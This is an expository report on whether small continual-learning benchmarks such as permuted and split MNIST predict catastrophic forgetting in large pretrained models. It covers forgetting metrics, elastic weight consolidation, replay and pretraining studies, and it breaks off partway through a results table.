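# Do Small Continual Learning Benchmarks Predict Forgetting in Large Pretrained Models?

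## What do the small benchmarks measure, and what could they predict?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training a neural network on later ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and continual learning researchers have studied it ever since. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets with little or no access to the earlier ones. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) give the example of a hospital that trains a diagnostic system on its own patients. A second hospital then refines the system on different patients, but the first hospital's records may not leave the building.

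Much of what researchers know about forgetting comes from small benchmarks, in which a small network starts from random weights and learns a sequence of artificial tasks made from a small dataset, usually of images. Developers first train the models that matter most today on large, broad data. The developers and their customers then train these models further, for example on medical text, following instructions, or refusing harmful requests. Each round of training may damage what the model learned in earlier rounds. Whether small benchmarks can help predict that damage depends on what they measure and which fact about the large model one hopes to predict.

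### How a network forgets

A neural network computes its answers with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on task A moves the weights toward values that give few errors on A. Training on task B then moves the same weights toward values that give few errors on B, without checking whether the network can still do A. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes forgetting to B changing weights that are important for A. Forgetting does not occur if examples of both tasks are mixed together, because training then moves the weights toward values that suit both. Such values usually exist. A large network can solve a task with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good setting for B close to the one already found for A, but ordinary training on B does not keep the weights near it.

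*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) points out that some simpler learning systems, such as support vector machines, have only one best setting for each task. Training on task B brings them to the same setting whatever they learned before, so they forget task A completely. The setting a neural network reaches depends on the weights it started with, which is one reason to suspect that a pretrained model may forget differently from one that starts from random weights.

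### Four benchmarks made from small pictures

The small benchmarks are built from small image datasets. *CL3*, a paper on a later training method, describes MNIST as 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals, vehicles and other objects. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same kind in 100 classes.

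Each task in permuted MNIST applies one random reordering of the pixel positions to every picture, so all tasks contain the same ten digits in different scrambles. Goodfellow and colleagues built it as a single pair of tasks to test whether a network would keep its representation of pen strokes and learn only a new mapping from pixels to strokes, much as a Spanish speaker learning Italian already knows what a verb conjugation is and only has to attach new words to it. This apparently did not happen. The networks coped with both tasks, but their first layer hardly changed during the second, which suggests that the later layers had adapted to the scrambled input instead. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a longer series of permutations to test continual learning. The benchmark was attractive for the control it offered, since every task is as hard as the original but needs a different solution.

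Farquhar and Gal object to this second use. They imagine a Mars rover that meets new terrain, and they compare a new permutation to a random rewiring of all the rover's sensors. Real new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones, so a network makes confident mistakes. A network given a new permutation is only uncertain, which makes the new task easier to learn without harm to the old. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, accepted the criticism but still reported results on permuted MNIST for consistency with other studies. A 2025 replication of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' work, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, still used the benchmark, alongside rotated MNIST.

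Benchmarks with the same name can differ in difficulty. Rotated MNIST, for example, rotates the digits by a fixed angle in each task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used 20 tasks with angles between 0 and 180 degrees. The 2025 replication used ten tasks in steps of 10 degrees, so neighbouring tasks look much alike.

The split benchmarks divide a dataset's classes into successive tasks without changing the images. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, made split MNIST by dividing the digits into five pairs, so the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. For their CIFAR benchmark, they used all of CIFAR-10 as the first task, followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. Later papers mostly use CIFAR-100 alone, split into ten or twenty tasks.

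| Benchmark | What differs between tasks | A typical sequence | Network | As used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Order of the pixels | 20 tasks, ten digits each | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 20 tasks, ten digits each | Two hidden layers of 100 units | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato |
| Split MNIST | Which digits appear | 5 tasks, two digits each | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Zenke and colleagues |
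| Split CIFAR-100 | Which objects appear | 20 tasks, five classes each | Reduced ResNet18, an image network with about 1.1 million weights | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato |

The MNIST network with two layers of 100 units has roughly 90,000 weights. Large language models have billions, sometimes hundreds of billions.

### Scoring what remains

Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn, and the experimenter tests it after each one on everything it has learned so far. The accuracies, in per cent, might be these:

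| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 94 | |
| After training on task 3 | 55 | 80 | 96 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (55 + 80 + 96) / 3 = 77. The forgetting score compares each earlier task's best previous result with its final one. Task 1 fell from 95 to 55, a loss of 40 points, and task 2 from 94 to 80, a loss of 14, so the score is (40 + 14) / 2 = 27. Task 3 does not count, because no later training has had a chance to harm it. In general, if a(i, j) stands for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and T is the number of tasks:

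average accuracy = mean over all j of a(T, j)

forgetting score = mean over j < T of [ best a(i, j) for i < T, minus a(T, j) ]

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a related measure, backward transfer, which compares a task's final accuracy with its accuracy right after the network learned it. In the example, backward transfer is −27. A negative value shows the average drop since the tasks were learned, and zero means no forgetting. The two measures differ when later training first improves accuracy on an old task and then reduces it. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes a task whose accuracy runs 70, 80, 60, 50 during training. The forgetting score is 30 points because it measures the drop from the peak, while backward transfer shows a drop of 20 because it measures from the initial accuracy.

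Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence without any method to reduce forgetting. Forgetting scores were 53 points on permuted MNIST, 52 on rotated MNIST and 31 on split CIFAR-100, and average accuracy ended at 44, 46 and 40 per cent. Training on all the tasks at once gave 87, 87 and 65 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from training on the tasks one after another.

A low forgetting score can be misleading, though, because a model that never learns the later tasks is unlikely to forget much of the earlier ones. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments on split MNIST, a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, cut forgetting to 8 points, but average accuracy reached only 56 per cent because the network had largely failed to learn the new digits. A fair comparison needs to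 measure both forgetting and new learning. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made one by training each kind of network under 25 random settings and plotting the lowest error on the new task at each level of error on the old. The equivalent curve for performance is the learning–forgetting frontier, the best old-task performance attainable at each level of new-task performance over all the settings tried.

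One further measure does without right and wrong answers. A classifier or a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. For a given input, with p the probabilities before an update and q those after it,

KL(p, q) = sum over outputs y of p(y) × log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

KL divergence is zero when the model's output probabilities are the same before and after the update. If a model gave two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the update and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural logarithms. For small changes of the weights, Chaudhry and colleagues approximate the average divergence by multiplying each weight's squared change by a factor for how strongly that weight influences the output probabilities, summing over all weights, and halving the result. KL divergence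 is convenient for large models because it needs no labelled test, but it counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that correct a mistake.

### One output layer or several

The same split of the same pictures can be an easy problem or a very hard one, depending on the network's output layer, which has one unit for each possible answer. The experimenter can give each task its own output layer and tell the network at test time which one to use. The network then only has to distinguish a 4 from a 5. Or all tasks can share a single layer of ten units, and the network has to distinguish a 4 from every other digit, including those that were never in the same task as the 4.

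Chaudhry and colleagues ran split MNIST without any remedy for forgetting. With separate output layers, average accuracy was 90.3 per cent and the forgetting score was 12 points, compared with 38.0 per cent and 62 points with a shared layer. They remark that the remedies they tested reduced forgetting almost to zero with separate layers, which gives the impression that the problem is solved.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort these variants by what the model knows when someone tests it. In task-incremental learning it always knows which task it faces, as a musician knows which instrument is in hand. One could then train a separate network for each task and have no forgetting at all, so the real challenge is to share what the tasks have in common. In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same while the circumstances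 change, as in driving through different weather. Class-incremental learning adds new answers that the model must tell apart from old ones: it learns cats and dogs, later cows and horses, and must then distinguish a cat from a cow. Split MNIST can take all three forms. The network may have to say which digit of a known pair it sees, whether the digit is even or odd, or which of ten digits it is.

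A large language model fits none of these neatly. It resembles the hard version because it has one output layer covering its whole vocabulary, but the user's request usually makes the task clear, as in the easy version. A small benchmark with a shared output layer may therefore exaggerate a kind of confusion that a clear request prevents. Researchers could also underestimate this confusion. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, warn that recent work on large models leans toward settings where the task is known or irrelevant, while systems in use still encounter new tasks that they have to recognise.

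### Two losses under one name

*Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, a survey by Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), explains that large language models are usually pretrained on a vast body of text to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from those before it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset. A different organisation often does this, sometimes after an intermediate stage of training on text from one field. For instance, a health-care institution may adapt a general model to medicine and want it to still reason and answer questions as before. The institution rarely has the original training data or the means to repeat the pretraining.

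Fine-tuning can cause two kinds of forgetting. If the institution fine-tunes the model first on radiology reports and then on billing codes, the model may get worse at radiology reports. Shi and colleagues call this loss of an earlier task in a sequence horizontal forgetting, and it is what the small benchmarks measure. The model may also get worse at arithmetic, French or ordinary conversation. This is vertical forgetting, the loss of general abilities acquired in pretraining, and it is usually the greater worry for people who fine-tune large models. Permuted MNIST and similar benchmarks cannot measure vertical forgetting, because a network that starts from random weights has no such abilities to lose. At most, these benchmarks can serve as an analogy for it, with pretraining as a very large first task.

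The analogy between small benchmarks and pretrained models is limited because forgetting is harder to measure in a pretrained model. Split MNIST has five tasks, each with its own test set, so the tests cover every task the model could forget. Nobody has a complete list of what a pretrained model could forget. Researchers can still compute a forgetting score by treating a set of general tests as the earlier tasks, but the score then covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Joost van de Weijer, a researcher on image models, uses the term "open-world forgetting" for losses that may occur in any of a large model's abilities.

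Bell and colleagues use "forgetting" in yet another sense, for a model that goes out of date because the world changes. This report does not count that as forgetting, because the model's weights have not changed.

### Five possible predictions

A small benchmark could predict whether forgetting occurs in large models, how severe it is, how it changes with model size and task similarity, which remedies work best, or what mechanism produces it. It could predict some of these correctly and not others. For example, if a remedy beat its rival by 40 points on split MNIST but by two points in a large language model, the benchmark would correctly predict which remedy works better but greatly overestimate its advantage.

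Whether forgetting occurs is the least demanding of these predictions, and researchers disagree even about this. Bell and colleagues write that large pretrained models have tended to forget less, but Van de Weijer reports catastrophic forgetting in image generators after updates that changed the weights only slightly.

The amount of forgetting on a small benchmark looks unlikely to predict the amount in a large model, since it varies widely even between experiments on the same small benchmark. Zenke and colleagues found that a network trained without any method to reduce forgetting had fallen to chance accuracy, 50 per cent, on the first two tasks of split MNIST by the end of the sequence. Its average over the five tasks could therefore be at most 80 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues got 90.3 per cent with a network of the same dimensions, also with separate output layers. The length of training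 alone can make a large difference. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on rotated MNIST, its accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 8 points with one pass over each task, 25 with two and 40 with five. A forgetting score depends on the whole training recipe, so it would be surprising if it stayed the same when the recipe, data and scale all changed at once.

Trends are more promising to predict than exact amounts of forgetting, because the direction of an effect can carry over to large models even when its size does not. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) tested the intuitive idea that a network forgets more when successive tasks differ more. The study used a pretrained network to turn each task into a list of numbers, estimated from these each task's difficulty and its distance from the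 next task, and compared the estimates with the final error rates of several continual learning methods. Error rose with the total difficulty of the tasks, but it had little or no correlation with the dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks, and sometimes a negative one. Final error includes both forgetting and failure to learn a task in the first place, so the result does not settle how similarity affects forgetting itself, but it is a reason not to assume that the intuitive trend holds. The effect of model size is even harder to study on these benchmarks, because most papers use only one or two small networks.

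For a practitioner, the most useful thing to know is probably how the remedies rank. Farquhar and Gal argue that the standard set-ups favour penalties on weight changes, such as EWC, over methods that revisit or regenerate old data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared networks on three pairs of tasks: the same task in two formats, two similar tasks, and two dissimilar ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, performed best on every pair, but the ranking of activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their input, changed from pair to pair. A single benchmark therefore cannot show which rankings will hold on other tasks.

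A mechanism could carry over even if all the numbers differ. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer a compact one. They start from the error on task 1 at the weights where training on it ended, and ask how much that error grows when later training shifts the weights by an amount Δw. If training on task 1 had settled, the error surface is level there and the slope contributes nothing. What remains, to a first approximation, is the curvature:

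forgetting ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task 1 error, and λ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures the greatest curvature in any direction. Forgetting should be small if the weights move little or if the error curves gently around the old solution. In experiments on rotated and permuted MNIST, this quantity tracked the measured loss closely. The formula isn't specific to digits or small networks, but it assumes that training on the old task had converged, and a model pretrained on everything at once may not be at a minimum of the error for arithmetic or for French.

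In October 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss continual learning for foundation models, meaning large models with broad pretraining. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), the seminar's report, calls for benchmarks that "go beyond synthetic task sequences" and reflect real use, such as adapting to one person over time or removing private information. It also says that scale, pretraining and architecture fundamentally change the balance between learning and retention, and calls for systematic studies of when scale alone reduces forgetting and when a model still needs an explicit remedy. Christopher Kanan, one of the seminar's organisers, argued that the aim should be to maximise retained competence and useful transfer per unit of computation, rather than to reduce forgetting.

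The seminar's working group on benchmarks judged current benchmarks "often artificial and insufficient". It noted that testing a large model can cost more than fine-tuning it, and suggested saving money with shorter task sequences and proxy or synthetic datasets, among other measures. The group on forgetting considered it often infeasible to retest a large model on everything it could do before. Researchers will therefore still need cheap substitutes, but a substitute is useful only if someone has checked which of its results hold for the large model.

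## What did the small benchmarks teach, and how well did it hold among small networks?

Most of the main results from the small benchmarks date from 2013 to 2020 and come from networks far smaller than the models now in use, so they are best read as history. A network that learns one task after another, with nothing done to prevent forgetting, loses much of what it learned first. EWC reduces this forgetting. Replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into later training, usually reduces it further. Before asking whether these lessons hold for large pretrained models, we should ask whether they held when researchers switched from one small benchmark to another.

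### Elastic weight consolidation

A good setting of the weights for task B probably lies near the one learned for task A, so one way to reduce forgetting is to penalise every weight equally for moving away from its old value. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried this on permuted MNIST, the network kept more of task A but could not learn task B properly, because the penalty restricted unimportant weights as much as important ones. EWC instead gives larger penalties to the weights that mattered more to task A, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare to attaching stiffer springs to them.

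The method has three steps:

1. Train the network on task A and save the final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate the importance F of each weight. For a sample of task A's examples, compute how steeply the log probability of the network's answer changes as the weight changes, square that slope, and average over the examples.
3. Train on task B, but minimise the error on B plus the penalty:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

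L_B is the ordinary error on task B, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.5. If their importances are 10 and 0.1, the first adds 1.25 to the total and the second adds only 0.0125. Training on B will therefore mostly change the less important weights. A third task adds another set of penalties, and the method never needs the old examples again.

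The importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities depend on its weights. Near a minimum of the error, this matrix equals the curvature of the error surface. The penalty therefore simplifies the formula by Mirzadeh and colleagues, ½ ΔwᵀHΔw, by ignoring how pairs of weights act together. It also requires little computation, since it needs only the first derivatives that training already calculates.

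With EWC, a network learned a long series of permutations with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained networks on ten Atari games in turn, counting one point for each game played at human level. The total stayed below one point without EWC, while a network trained with it learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks. The score fell even when they added noise only where EWC's Fisher estimate implied that it would make no difference, which showed that the estimate understated the importance of some weights.

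### Replay

In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested a very simple form of replay. A small memory held a few examples of each class the network had seen. At every training step, the program took ten examples from the current task and ten at random from the memory, adjusted the weights once on all twenty, and then updated the memory with new examples. The network saw each task's data only once and had a separate output layer for each task.

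These were the forgetting scores, in points, when the memory held a single example per class:

| | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Split CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29 | 27 | 26 | 13 |
| EWC | 18 | 27 | 21 | 14 |
| Replay | 12 | 13 | 12 | 3 |

MiniImageNet contains photographs in 100 classes, and CUB contains photographs of 200 kinds of birds. Only the CUB network was pretrained. Replay did best on all four benchmarks, but EWC's benefit varied widely. It removed 11 points of forgetting on permuted MNIST and none on split CIFAR-100. Someone who had tested EWC only on permuted MNIST would have expected it to help much more on split CIFAR-100.

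Storing just one example per class helps a surprising amount. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had thought it obvious that a network trained repeatedly on a few stored examples would memorise them and learn nothing general. Chaudhry and colleagues checked this on two tasks from rotated MNIST, with ten stored digits. After the network had learned the first task, further training on the ten digits alone reduced its accuracy on that task from 85 to 40 per cent, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would have predicted. When the network trained on the ten digits together with the second task, it still memorised the digits perfectly, but it retained more of the first task than when it trained on the second task alone. The new data apparently prevented the network from fitting the stored digits too narrowly. This protection depended on the tasks being compatible. When the rotations made the tasks nearly contradict each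 other, since an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, training on the mixture left accuracy on the first task at only 30 per cent.

The best way to fill the memory depended on its size. On split CIFAR-100 with one example per class, keeping the latest example of every class gave 56 per cent average accuracy, compared with 53 for a random sample of everything seen. With 13 examples per class, the random sample gave 69 per cent, about the same as training on all the tasks at once, while keeping the latest examples gave 64.

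In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained a ResNet18 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Its accuracy on the first five fell by close to 40 points without any remedy, 20 with EWC and 5 with replay. They also varied the strength of the EWC penalty and the share of replayed examples, so the results for EWC and replay apply to particular settings. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) quotes these figures as a baseline for its own experiments on pretrained models.

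The 2020 study also found that forgetting came mainly from the layers near the output, which changed a lot during the second task, while layers near the input hardly changed. Resetting the last layers to their earlier values restored much of the accuracy on the first task. EWC and replay work differently, but both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping these last layers stable. The pattern appeared in three kinds of image network and on benchmarks made from both CIFAR datasets, so it held more consistently than most of the scores did.

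### Rankings that changed with the tasks

In 2013, rankings were already changing from one pair of tasks to another. Srivastava and colleagues had reported that a network forgets less if its units compete in small groups and only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. They used one pair of tasks and trained one network in each case. Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the test with three pairs: permuted MNIST, judging whether Amazon reviews of two kinds of products were positive or negative, and a combination of reviews and digits. Under ordinary training, the competing units gave the worst results of all the combinations tested on the two kinds of reviews. On reviews and digits, they reached the best performance on the new task. The older sigmoid function, which squeezes a unit's output into the range from 0 to 1, was also the worst choice under some conditions and the best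 under others.

Dropout's success looked like the more general finding because it held across all three kinds of task pair, but each experiment had only two tasks. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on longer series of permutations, dropout alone could not prevent errors from building up.

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) tested whether results on MNIST carry over to harder data. They used bird photographs from CUB and sound recordings in 100 classes, both of which pretrained networks had first turned into lists of numbers. Their main score is the average accuracy on everything learned so far, divided by the accuracy of a network trained on all the data at once, so 1 is ideal.

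In the first experiment, each task scrambled the inputs in a new way, as in permuted MNIST. EWC raised the score from 0.70 to 0.75 on digits and from 0.64 to 0.76 on birds, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.25 on sounds, where the network retained less of the first task and learned the new ones less well. In the second experiment, new classes arrived one at a time. EWC scored at most 0.13 on any dataset, while GeppNet, a method that stores and replays all earlier data, scored 0.92 on digits, 0.59 on birds and 0.95 on sounds. But GeppNet had done badly on the scrambled data because it hardly learned the new tasks. The third experiment trained one network on birds and then sounds, or the reverse, and EWC was the best method in both orders. No single method was best in all three experiments, even though one research group ran them all on networks of similar size.

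### When nobody says which task it is

To expose the weaknesses that the usual test designs hide in EWC and similar methods, Farquhar and Gal propose five requirements:

- Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes confuses them.
- All tasks share one output layer.
- Nobody tells the network at test time which task it faces.
- The network cannot freely train on old tasks again.
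- There are more than two tasks.

Split MNIST with a shared output layer is the simplest benchmark that meets all five. EWC and the related method variational continual learning recognised only the two most recent digits, while replay with generated digits was nearly perfect. This difference disappeared with separate output layers, where all the methods did well. It also disappeared when the network trained with a shared layer but the experimenters ruled out answers from other tasks at test time. The networks could therefore still distinguish a 0 from a 1, but with all ten answers open they might classify a 1 as a 7 because they had been trained on sevens more recently. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, describes the general difficulty as learning to distinguish classes that never appear together in training.

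The replay method in this comparison was Farquhar and Gal's own, but van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, reached a similar result with other versions of replay. They ran split and permuted MNIST in each of the three forms that van de Ven and colleagues later described: the network knows the task, does not know it but need not identify it, or must work it out. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent:

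| | Split, task known | Split, task unknown | Split, must infer task | Permuted, task known | Permuted, task unknown | Permuted, must infer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Replay of generated digits | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
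| All tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

EWC's accuracy on the same pictures falls from 98.6 per cent to 20.0 per cent when the only change is what the network has to work out. A network would score 20 per cent if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight.

The first column shows that the easiest form of the benchmark is saturated. Every other remedy that van de Ven and Tolias tested with separate output layers scored between 99.1 and 99.6 per cent, against 99.7 for training on everything at once. This form can still distinguish a remedy from no remedy, but it leaves almost no room to rank the remedies.

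Learning without Forgetting was among the best methods on split MNIST with known tasks, but on permuted MNIST it did worse than using no remedy at all. The method stores no old examples. It runs the new task's pictures through a copy of the old network and trains the new network to keep giving the same answers to them. Van de Ven and Tolias presume that it failed on permuted MNIST because the random scrambling left the inputs of the different tasks uncorrelated.

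EWC's results also depend on tuning. Several earlier studies had found it ineffective on split MNIST even with known tasks. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6 per cent after searching a much wider range of penalty strengths and choosing one several orders of magnitude larger than usual. The penalty had to be so large because telling two digits apart is easy. The slopes are almost zero by the end of training, which makes the estimated importances tiny. Hsu, Liu and Kira (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, also searched for the best strength separately in each form of permuted MNIST. Such a search would be hard to run without the old data.

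Permuted MNIST also makes EWC look better than it is because the network is less certain of its predictions when it starts a new task. Farquhar and Gal measured this uncertainty early in the second task and got 0.453 on permuted MNIST but only 0.003 on split MNIST, where the network confidently mistook new digits for old ones. The training signal at the output layer is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, so confident mistakes produce large changes to the weights, which overwhelm the penalty meant to protect the old task. Multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 on split MNIST did not help significantly, and Farquhar and Gal concluded that it was wrong in direction as well as size.

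Their experiments support some of the five requirements more strongly than others. Letting the network go through the whole sequence five times still revealed the weakness of EWC-like methods, so breaking the rule against retraining does not make a test misleading in the same way. Harder images did little to make up for a poor design. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothes in place of digits, separate output layers again made the methods look similar. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) still argues that permuted MNIST is an unreliable indicator, but reports results on it.

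### Is a similar task safer than a different one?

Nguyen and colleagues found little or no correlation between the final error and the dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks. This may be because forgetting first rises and then falls as tasks become less alike.

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues ran two experiments whose results seemed to contradict each other. In the first, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less if both pairs were of the same kind. In the second, the network learned two animals and two objects together before learning a new pair, and it forgot more about the old classes that resembled the new ones. The researchers explain that a network trained only on objects has no reason to represent animals very differently, so learning animals interferes with what it learned about objects. A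 network that has learned both keeps them further apart, so a new pair interferes less with the kind it doesn't resemble. When they blended the second task's images with images from the first in varying proportions, forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend.

In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with a version of permuted MNIST that scrambles only a central square of each picture. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had introduced this variant to compare two square sizes. The tasks are identical when the square's side is 0 pixels, and the whole picture is scrambled when it is 28. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units forgot most when the side was between 16 and 24 pixels. With only 20 units per layer, the peak was much less pronounced, and a full scramble caused about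 as much forgetting as a partial one.

A simple mathematical model gives the same pattern. It is a linear model with p weights, trained on data that vary in d independent directions. The second task is the first with its inputs randomly rotated within m of the p dimensions. The share α = m/p measures how different the tasks are, and β = 1 − d/p measures overparameterization, meaning how many more weights the model has than the data require. For a model with many dimensions, the expected forgetting in the worst case, on a standardised scale, approaches

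α²(1 − α)² when β is close to 1

2α when β is 0

The first expression is 0 for identical tasks, rises to 0.0625 when half the dimensions change, and returns to 0 when all of them change. The second rises steadily from 0 to 2.

Identical tasks cause no forgetting because they require the same answers. Completely different tasks cause little forgetting in a heavily overparameterized model. In a space with very many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so training along one barely affects the other. Tasks of intermediate similarity overlap enough to interfere and differ enough for the interference to cause errors. A model with few spare dimensions cannot keep different tasks apart, so the most different task causes the most forgetting.

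Standard permuted MNIST, which scrambles all the pixels, therefore tests a wide network past the amount of scrambling that causes the most forgetting. The result also makes it hard to predict how task similarity affects forgetting in a large pretrained model. Such a model has billions of weights but has also learned from an enormous amount of text, so it is unclear how much spare room it has in this sense. Goldfarb and colleagues analyze two tasks in a linear model without pretraining and do not claim that their theory extends further.

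### What small benchmarks are good for

Much of the case against the small benchmarks rests on experiments that were practical only because the benchmarks were small. Farquhar and Gal changed one feature of the test at a time and averaged their measurements of the training signal over 100 runs. van de Ven and Tolias repeated each experiment 20 times. In Chaudhry and colleagues' study, training on split CIFAR-100 took 87 seconds without a remedy, 116 with replay and 159 with EWC. Nobody could afford to train a large language model from scratch 20 times to check whether a difference between two remedies was due to chance.

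Small benchmarks also let researchers control how similar the tasks are. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that permutation tasks are a best case, but defend them as a starting point for theory, partly because the relation between the tasks can be described exactly in mathematical terms. It would be much harder to say how similar a set of medical questions is to a set of legal ones, let alone vary that similarity while keeping everything else the same.

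The basic results are also repeatable. The 2025 replication of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on permuted MNIST, as in the original, and also on rotated MNIST, though it made learning new tasks slightly harder. This confirms the effect on these benchmarks, but the replication used the same favourable conditions, so it cannot show that the effect holds elsewhere.

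### From one small benchmark to a large model

Permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100 have much more in common with each other than either has with a large language model. If EWC helps on one but not the other, its success gives little reason to expect that it will help in a large model. Its failure on the other benchmark does not show that it will fail in a large model either, since the large model might share the conditions under which EWC works.

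It therefore helps to know why a result failed to carry over. EWC failed when the network had to infer the task, which may matter less for a language model whose user states the task in the request. Learning without Forgetting presumably failed because the new inputs were uncorrelated with the old ones. Text for a new task usually shares words and grammar with earlier text, so split MNIST may be the better guide for that method. These are only hypotheses about large models, but researchers can test them.

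Small benchmarks are so similar that agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nearly all of them involve classifying images into a few classes, with clear boundaries between tasks. Remedies that all score 99 per cent on an easy benchmark may still differ greatly on a harder problem.

Replay's advantage over EWC is the ranking with the broadest support, and it was largest when the network had to infer the task. But EWC beat the replay of generated digits by two points on permuted MNIST with known tasks, and it beat GeppNet by a wide margin on Kemker and colleagues' scrambled data.

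## Do pretrained models forget less than networks trained from scratch?

A large pretrained model has more weights than the networks in the small benchmarks, usually a different architecture, and starting weights that already encode a great deal about images or text. If it forgets less, any of these differences could be the reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares remedies on a pretrained vision transformer and on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and notes that such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. A cleaner experiment uses the same network throughout and changes only its starting weights.

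### One network, two sets of starting weights

*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2023) compares pretrained and randomly initialized versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights. Both versions of each network were trained on the same task sequences, with all other settings kept the same. The networks were always given the task's identity at test time, which is the easiest form of continual learning.

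A pretrained network would have an unfair advantage if it had already seen the classes in the later tasks. Developers usually pretrain ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which shares many classes with CIFAR-100. Mehta and colleagues therefore removed 267 related classes from ImageNet and pretrained their own network on the rest. For instance, they dropped all kinds of buildings because CIFAR-100 contains castles.

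Three of the sequences each split a single dataset into tasks. Split YahooQA had five tasks, each with two topics of questions from Yahoo Answers. Split CIFAR-50 had five tasks of ten classes, and Split CIFAR-100 had 20 tasks of five classes. In the other two, every task was a different dataset. The image sequence combined CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits, house numbers, letters and clothes, and the text sequence combined news, encyclopedia entries, Yahoo questions, and reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

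These are the results without any remedy for forgetting. Forgetting scores are in points, and initial accuracy is the average accuracy, in per cent, on each task just after the network learned it:

| Sequence | Forgetting, random weights | Forgetting, pretrained | Initial accuracy, random weights | Initial accuracy, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split YahooQA | 26.4 | 9.5 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Split CIFAR-50 | 23.7 | 7.1 | 66.4 | 93.4 |
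| Split CIFAR-100 | 39.1 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 95.8 |
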